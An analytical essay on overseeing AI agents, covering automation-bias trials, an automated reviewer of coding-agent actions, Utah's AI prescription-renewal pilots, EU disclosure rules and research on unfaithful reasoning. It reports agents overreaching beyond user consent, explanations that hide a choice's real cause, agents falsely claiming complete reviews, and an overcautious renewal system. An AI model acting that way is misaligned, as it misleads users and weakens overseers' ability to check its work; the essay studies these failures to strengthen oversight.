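Many personal agents will probably never fall under Article 14. Agents that buy home insurance for a consumer or fill in forms for a parent don't obviously belong to any high-risk category. The doctor's renewal agent might count as high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device, in which case the later date would probably apply.

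The article's main weakness is that it only requires a design that makes oversight possible. A provider could arguably comply by supplying clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, without measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Wrong advice misled the 44 physicians even though they had 20 hours of training, which is far more than a warning. Regulators could close much of this gap by treating oversight as effective only if the provider has tested it with real reviewers and known errors.

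### Better prompts

Designers can reduce the number of prompts and improve their content. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to send those without asking but still ask about new recipients. The interface could also tell people who choose "ask" how many prompts to expect and show them a few examples.

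The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on ratings from three models from other developers. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

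This is encouraging because the traffic light showed physicians where to look and left the decision to them. However, the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. The light would also stay green if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the agent's. That should make it harder to agree without thinking, but there is little evidence on whether the order matters. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

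### Automated first review

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with a reviewing model. Ordinary software rules first allow edits inside the user's current project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The reviewing model checks everything else in two stages. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to err on the side of flagging, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

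Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and the model wrongly blocked 0.4%. In a second test, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the model missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite its history.

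The 17% isn't directly comparable with the overreach that people approved in Yan's experiment, because the tasks were very different. Anthropic also drew its 52 cases from actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. The company itself recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Automated review may help most by reducing the number of actions people are asked to approve. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 50 of which are overreach. If a person has to approve every action, only one prompt in 200 concerns overreach. At the rates Anthropic measured, the reviewing model would flag about 42 of the 50, plus about 40 harmless actions. The person would then see about 82 prompts, few enough to give each some thought, and about half of them would concern overreach.

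The amount of overreach that goes ahead depends heavily on whether people review the flagged actions or the software refuses them. If people approved 46% of the flagged overreach, as they did under automated review in Yan's simulation, about 19 of the 42 overreaching actions would go ahead, in addition to the eight that the model missed. If the software refused all 82 flagged actions, only the eight would go ahead, but 40 harmless actions would be blocked too. Anthropic chose refusal as the default. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way, and a person steps in after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. This works well for tasks that can be done safely in several ways, but it suits prescriptions less, since a patient whose renewal the software refuses may have no other way to get the tablets in time.

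Automated review may also make people less alert to whatever it doesn't flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers found 71% of certain cancers when they worked alone, but 39% when they used an AI system that failed to mark those cancers. A doctor who gets used to warnings about kidney results might likewise assume that no warning means no problem.

### Planted errors and second reviewers

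A clinic can measure *d* directly by planting errors. Airport security has long done this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The harness could occasionally show the doctor a fictitious renewal with an obvious reason to refuse it, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and record the doctor's answer. If the doctor approved it, the harness would cancel the renewal and tell the doctor what was wrong.

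The trials with erroneous advice show that planted errors can expose automation bias, but it is unclear whether regular tests also make reviewers of AI agents more careful. Each test takes a reviewer's time, and a clinic needs many of them because a doctor who catches ten of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere between about 30% and 70%. The errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, or doctors will learn to spot the tests. Such testing is practical for someone who reviews hundreds of renewals a month, but a consumer who approves five purchases a month would find fictitious ones annoying and learn little from them.

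A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers judge independently. If each catches half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter, but if the second sees that the first approved and goes along with it, they still miss half. People defer to colleagues as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from a machine or a human expert. Article 14 requires independent review in one area, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

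The second reviewer can be an AI model. In Swedish breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women there that compared this with AI-supported reading. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. Reading mammograms is a narrow, well-studied task, and a model that checks prescriptions would need its own trial. But the result suggests that a clinic could sensibly have a doctor and a separate model assess each risky renewal without seeing the other's answer, and bring in a second doctor only when they disagree.

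## When an agent may act without prior review

Checking every action takes time that doctors could spend on patients, so clinics need to know when they can safely stop. Utah is trying to find out with an AI system from the company Doctronic, which has handled residents' requests to renew their prescriptions since December 2025. At first a physician checked each renewal before it went to the pharmacy, and the state planned to remove that check in stages. Deseret News (2026) quotes a press release describing this as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in medical decisions about renewals.

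Utah normally reserves prescription decisions for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lawmakers created in 2024, can temporarily relax such a rule if the relevant regulator agrees. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms, which the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed in October 2025 for 12 months. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

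### A renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient in Utah is running out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The patient creates a Doctronic account and proves their identity by uploading an ID and a selfie, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). They photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches the ID. It also queries Surescripts, a service that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

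The AI then takes a short medical history. It confirms how and why the patient takes the drug, and asks whether it is working, what side effects and allergies they have, and what else they take. It also asks about recent changes in their health and whether they have had the laboratory tests they were due. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the system also screens for drug interactions using First Data Bank, a drug database.

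The AI can only continue an existing treatment. It can renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or remotely. If the AI finds conflicting information, a possible complication or anything else outside its guidelines, it passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

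If nothing stops the renewal, the system sends it to the pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. A pharmacist who has doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The system logs every decision point for later review.

These checks confirm who the patient is and what they were taking, but they reveal less about the patient's health. Surescripts shows that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril, but it doesn't show the results of the patient's last blood test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists kidney function among the information that may be missing, and notes that it matters for some blood-pressure drugs and for the diabetes drug metformin. If a recent test had shown a problem and nobody had told the patient, the AI could ask every question on its list and still renew the prescription.

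The office considered making Doctronic obtain a full health record, or arrange a free video appointment, before renewing any prescription. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to suggest these options and record why a patient declines them, partly because ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. In many clinics, a covering doctor approves a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. A strict rule could also exclude many of the people the pilot might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

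It is fair to compare the AI with ordinary practice rather than with an ideal doctor, but the office concedes that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least meets the patient. Its other main argument is that the list of drugs already excludes those for which a full record matters most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is weaker, because the list includes metformin and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the same memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first chlorthalidone refill.

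### How Utah removes the check

Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement for Doctronic's Utah pilot requires physicians to review every prescription renewal in phase two, and Healthesystems also reads it that way. In April 2026 the state also told its medical board that a clinician must review each phase-two renewal soon after the AI issues it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check a 10% sample, which would mean physicians never see nine out of ten wrong renewals.

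Utah has since approved other pilots with the same structure. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of it with Doctronic. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
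|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients (original terms) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Sample, weekly |

Reviewing a prescription after it is issued can prevent harm only if the review happens before the pharmacy hands over the drug. Nolla's daily reviews might catch some errors in time. The Doctronic agreement sets no deadline for reviews in phase two.

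Sampling does even less for individual patients. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and 20 of them are seriously wrong. A 5% sample would contain one of them on average, and would have a 36% chance of containing none. A sample of this size can show whether the error rate is rising sharply, but nearly all the patients with a wrong renewal would have to rely on the pharmacist to notice the error.

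The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold, such as a minimum agreement rate. Legion's system, by contrast, must exceed 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

Legion's first test allows at most four disagreements in 250. A system that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in eight by luck. The second test is much harder to pass by luck. A system that physicians would agree with 98% of the time in the long run would pass about one time in 200. However, during the second test the AI is already issuing prescriptions before anyone checks them.

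Utah later tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the rule originally required 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. It now requires 250 for each group of medications, and the office must approve the move. This is a clear improvement, because good results with allergy tablets are weak evidence about blood thinners.

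### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
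|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second sided with the AI | 43 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more, such as a confirmatory laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives only the 97% figure and calls the results "very reasonable".

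"Either physician agreed" is a lenient standard because the second physician sees only the renewals the first objected to, so a second opinion can only help the AI. If two physicians each objected to 9% of renewals independently and at random, at least one would still approve 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.09 × 0.09). Under a stricter standard that required both to approve, Utah's approval rate would be at most 91%, and it would be lower if second physicians had found problems among the 655 renewals that the first ones approved.

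The second opinions do show that physicians often disagree with each other. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* makes the stronger claim that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. How often reviewers agree with each other is a sensible benchmark for a judgement on which competent doctors differ.

However, two physicians and the AI can agree and all be wrong. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a kidney result missing from the AI's file would also be missing from theirs. They were Doctronic's own physicians, and they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment, so they may have deferred to it (automation bias). Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small. In a better test, independent physicians would have the patient's full record and decide before seeing the AI's answer.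 The state has begun an independent evaluation.

Both 91% and 97% are below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion's system. The pilots cover different drugs, but it is hard to see why a list that includes blood thinners should have a lower pass mark than one limited to psychiatric maintenance drugs.

Physicians judged that the AI also sent about 87 of every 1,000 patients to a physician unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. According to the state's data sheet, overcaution is appropriate in a new system and the office isn't in a hurry to reduce it. That seems right, particularly because tuning would make the existing evidence out of date. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that a cautious system recommended, and they might agree with a smaller share of the borderline renewals that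 tuning would add.

### What an absence of harm can show

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its system and the physicians disagreed.

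No harm among a few hundred patients is compatible with a fairly high rate of harm. If each patient has a chance *p* of serious harm, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no harm is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the result is

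*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2%. For 1,250 patients, the total for the first two phases, the limit falls to 0.24%.

The rule for when to ask used a made-up probability of 0.0002 that a renewal with no new test results is unwanted. Showing that the real figure is no higher would take 15,000 consecutive renewals with none unwanted. A pilot of a few hundred patients will not reach that number, but a popular service could reach it fairly quickly.

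We can learn even less from phase one than the formula suggests. Those patients received only renewals that a physician had approved, so a clean record is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The cases where physicians objected show what the AI would have done alone, so the state should base its decision on the serious errors physicians caught, not on harm to patients. Some harm also takes months to appear, and a patient who is hospitalized may not think to tell Doctronic.

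Ordinary use also reveals little about people who try to trick the system. The office received a report from an outside red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, which identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. That should reassure honest patients, but an AI that issues prescriptions without review is a more attractive target than one with a physician checking every renewal. The state should therefore repeat these tests before each phase.

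### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. They warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

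The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce said medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The reply is convincing about phase one, when suspending the pilot would have protected few people because a physician already reviewed the AI's decisions before they reached the pharmacy. It is less convincing about what comes next, because the agreement sets no numerical benchmark for the system to meet. The board describes how doctors should handle refills. If many doctors in fact approve requests from a queue with little review, patients may already be staying on the wrong treatment for years, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement.

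The American College of Physicians took a narrower position that seems easier to defend. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective, with physician oversight and a system for reporting harm. This would let the pilot keep collecting evidence with the check in place.

In response to the dispute, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set up a joint working group with the board and removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the sedative butalbital from the pilot's drug list. It will also send new proposals to outside evaluators. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic's system was still in phase one. The pilot's original term ran until October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision by the office. The office had no robust evidence of benefits in its early status report because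 it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### First prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because no doctor has chosen the treatment beforehand. Adults with mild or moderate acne upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the AI recommends a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients then have weekly check-ins and that the company's clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working.

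This pilot may well be less dangerous than Doctronic's, even though starting a treatment usually calls for more judgement than continuing one. The AI can select only from approved creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne. By the rule of three, if 100 patients were treated without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be 3%. That uncertainty would be alarming for a blood thinner, but there are few ways for an acne cream to cause serious harm, so even before the pilot starts, the state has good reason to expect a much lower rate.

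Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. Both figures come from the company. The legal position is unsettled because Utah can waive only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

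The company already hopes to expand the service, and the adviser would like to offer it to patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Each change would need its own evidence, since a record of safe acne treatment is almost no evidence that an AI can tell influenza from a more serious illness.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Utah's tests use the physician's judgement as the right answer, so every disagreement counts against the AI. That makes sense only while the physician is more likely than the AI to be right. If the AI is better than its reviewer, review can lower the quality of care, because the reviewer will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

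There is now good evidence that AI can outperform physicians at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in Science in October 2026, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

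A reviewer who is worse than the AI can still be useful, as long as they know when to overrule it. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, and *f* the chance that the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. Review improves accuracy if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

On the hard cases, MAI-DxO's error rate, *e*, was 0.17. Suppose a physician would correct 30% of its errors and overrule 10% of its right answers. In 100 cases, review would fix about five answers and spoil about eight, so accuracy would fall from 83% to about 80%. Review by this physician would raise accuracy only if they overruled fewer than about 6% of the right answers. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so the reviewer has to overrule a smaller share of the right answers for review to help.

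The same may already be true of Utah's renewals. For every 1,000 requests, the first physician held up 65 renewals, and second physicians thought 43 of those could have gone ahead. If the second physicians were right, review delayed about two sound renewals for each one that needed more information.

But a wrong renewal can damage someone's kidneys, while asking for a laboratory result may mean only a short wait. Review is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one unsound renewal outweighs about two unnecessary delays and the time physicians spend reading another 30 or so requests. It probably is for a blood thinner and probably isn't for an allergy tablet. It also could fail to be worthwhile for a patient who is about to run out of an important drug.

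It is uncertain how well the MAI-DxO result would apply to real patients. In a simulation, a doctor or an AI promptly gets accurate information on request, whereas real patients forget which medicines they take and miss appointments. Very hard published cases also favour a system with broad knowledge over a generalist, who in practice could often call a specialist. The AI's lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33 on the more typical cases, and it may fall further on routine renewals, where a doctor has less to get wrong.

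Diagnosis is only part of acting for a patient. An agent that diagnoses high blood pressure correctly can still renew the wrong dose because the patient photographed an old bottle, or send the prescription to the wrong pharmacy. A test of diagnosis can't reveal these errors. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. In the pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason to test an agent on the job it will do.

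Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed. An AI that overlooks a drug interaction will overlook it for every patient who takes those drugs, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. A faulty update could also introduce the error everywhere on the same day. But once someone finds a shared error, the provider can correct it for everybody and use the action record to trace the patients affected, which is nearly impossible when 1,000 doctors each make their own mistakes. The harm from a shared error therefore depends mostly on how quickly someone notices it, and a monthly 5% sample is a slow way to find one. A provider could limit the harm by capping daily renewals of each drug until a reviewed sample shows no errors.

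Greater accuracy also doesn't settle who is responsible for the errors that remain. Every renewal in Utah carries a licensed physician's name, but in the later phases that physician may not have seen it before it was sent. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), health law professor Michelle Mello said courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a doctor would be.

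These problems are reasons to remove prior review for one kind of action at a time, not to keep it for everything. For vitamin D or an allergy tablet, both on Doctronic's list, a few hundred well-checked renewals seem enough to justify removing it. For the blood thinner apixaban, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposes that the AI ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each refill and pass the case to a physician if any answer is yes. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Conditions like these are better than having a doctor click through a queue, because they bring in a person when the AI is likely to be missing something.

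Permission to act without review should also lapse when the agent changes. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. If Doctronic replaces its model or tunes it to approve more renewals, physicians should again check each renewal before it is issued, until the new version has passed the same tests. In a service that handles thousands of renewals a month, this testing might take only a few days for the most common drugs.

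## What an agent must disclose, and to whom

When no one reviews an agent's actions beforehand, its user learns what happened mainly from the agent's own report, and other people may never learn that an agent was involved. The "transparency" that companies and regulators often call for covers five different disclosures, and an agent can make any one of them without the others.

| What to disclose | Who needs it | When |
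|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | People it communicates with or whose affairs it handles | At first contact |
| Whom it acts for | People and businesses it deals with | Before they rely on anything it agrees to |
| What it is doing or has done | The user, and later an auditor or court | During the task, and for as long as anyone might dispute the result |
| Why it did so | The user, a reviewer, or an affected person who objects | Before an approval, and when someone challenges the result |
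| How it performed in tests | Clinics and others choosing an agent, and regulators | Before first use and after each significant change |

An agent should disclose different information to different parties, because disclosing everything to everyone would do harm. When an agent applies for an insurance policy, the insurer needs to know that the applicant is software and whom it represents. If the insurer could also read the agent's reasoning, it might learn the most that the user would pay. The user should see that reasoning and know who pays the agent's provider.

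### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, mainly concerns the first disclosure. Providers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, and organisations must label deep fakes. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to a press release from the European Commission (2026). A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies face the lower of the two.

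The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the first rule to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. Article 50, as the guidelines summarise it, requires only the disclosure that the agent is artificial. The guidelines aren't binding, so a provider could ask a court to reject the other requirement. But that requirement is useful, because a school that receives an email from "an AI assistant" can't do much with it until it knows which parent the assistant works for.

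When an agent writes in its user's name, the duty to disclose depends largely on who sends the message. A message needs no label if the user asks for a draft, reads it and sends it, because the recipient is dealing with the user. If the agent sends an email itself under a standing rule, the recipient is dealing with an AI, and the European Commission suggests a label at the top of the email. A provider can't avoid the duty merely because the user could have reviewed the message.

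This seems a sensible place to draw the line, since people have long signed letters that someone else drafted. But it depends on the user reading the draft. Someone who clicks "send" on forty drafts in a row has hardly reviewed them, and the recipients can't tell.

The school consent form is a harder case because the European Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange, and a form mostly sends information one way. But staff may write back with a question, and the agent may answer it. Under the guidelines, a provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people should build it to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. On that reading, the agent should identify itself on the form, even if the form has no box for it.

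The duty falls on the provider. The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so if a parent tells the agent to leave out the label and it does, the provider has probably violated the Act but the parent probably hasn't.

Disclosure is not required when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A diagnostic assistant that only trained health professionals can use would qualify, but an agent that emails the public would not, because most people can't reliably tell its writing from a person's.

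### Agents that don't identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally left disclosure to their customers. The index describes agents as of 31 December 2025, seven months before Article 50 applied, so practice may have improved since.

Websites also struggle to recognise agents. Only seven of the 30 agents published stable technical identifiers that a site could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent put a digital signature on each request, which websites can check against a key that OpenAI has published.

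A signature of this kind proves which company's agent is calling, but not who the user is or what the user allowed. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that a service check who runs the agent, whose authority it carries and whether the request stays within that authority, then send the user a receipt.

Loosemore also warns that many agents will never identify themselves. An agent working in the user's own browser sends a website the same cookies and account details as the user would. A service should therefore treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is acting. For important actions, it should cap spending, ask the person to confirm and offer a way to undo.

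This is good advice even where disclosure is compulsory, because dishonest agents won't comply. In the insurance case, the old insurer could have emailed the customer before ending the policy: "You will lose flood cover on 30 November. Do you want to go ahead?" That question would have protected the household even if the insurer didn't know an agent had sent the cancellation.

### What providers publish about safety

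A clinic choosing an agent can't learn much about its safety from public documents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents, such as test results, protections against misuse and known incidents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Across all 45 kinds of information in the index, including prices and features, they found nothing for only 17% of entries.

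| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 66% |
| Browser agents | 60% |
| Chat applications with tools | 44% |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Providers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other providers sometimes pointed to tests of the underlying model, but those tests don't cover the agent's tools or harness. In AuthorizationBench, the same model overreached more often in one company's harness than in another's, so a report on the model alone could mislead a buyer.

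A company with an empty entry may still have tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and didn't test the agents themselves. They invited the companies to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. But a clinic can't tell whether a provider tested carefully and didn't disclose it or never tested at all.

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index was still the latest in early December 2026. Several of the products it covers have changed considerably since it came out, so its figures are better evidence of what companies chose to publish than of how safe their agents are now.

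### Why a stated reason may not be the real cause

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not show how the model reached its decision, even though it appears to. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it correctly describes what in the model's computation caused the output. For example, an explanation would be unfaithful if it gave a persuasive medical argument for a diagnosis that depended on an irrelevant pattern in the data.

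Researchers can test a model's stated reason for a choice by changing one thing in the request and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), typically collecting 30 responses to each version of the request. In one case, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

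A shopping agent could similarly recommend an insurer because it appears first in a list, but give its excellent reviews as the reason. The reviews might be excellent, so checking them wouldn't reveal that the agent chose the insurer for its position.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran tests with a planted cue, either the user's opinion or a hint in an exam question, and asked the models why they had answered as they did. They then trained the models on explanations of their own past behaviour and asked again. The table shows how often a model named the cue as a reason.

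| Model | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Hint mattered | Hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Before training, the models' explanations rarely mentioned the user's opinion when it had influenced their answers. After training, the smaller model cited that opinion almost as often when it had made no difference as when it had, so its explanations sounded more candid but were no more informative. The larger model improved, but it still cited the user's opinion as an influence in about 30% of the cases where the opinion had no effect.

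These models are weaker than the ones inside leading agents, and *Phineas and Ferb* is a single example the researchers chose. Measurements of faithfulness also depend on the method. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured rate at which agents' actions didn't match their stated conclusions varied about tenfold depending on how researchers extracted the conclusion from the text.

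Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which changes to a request would alter the model's behaviour. The AI did no better with the tools than when it only read the conversation.

Stated reasons are still useful when they contain something a person can check, such as the date of the kidney test behind a renewal. A good justification may be enough for someone deciding whether to approve an action. An investigator who wants to know whether a commission influenced the agent needs the cause of the action, and changing the commission and rerunning the agent is a better way to find it than asking the agent.

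### Agents that overstate their work

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes cases where an agent's stated reasoning does not match its computation from cases where its stated behaviour does not match its actual behaviour. The second kind of mismatch is much easier to detect, because an investigator can compare the agent's report with a log of its tool calls.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for 12 models. They gave agents five review tasks, such as checking a company's billing software for security flaws or turning a backlog of work into a plan. The model could take in all the files for a task at once, and the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model.

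The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The researchers had planted defects in the files to see the consequences of skipping files.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

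In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that anything was missing. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that more checking was needed.

Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents made them open more files, but their reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest, and the Claude models' reports became more misleading. More capable models didn't report the gaps more honestly. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may reward reports that look successful because a grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the work was finished.

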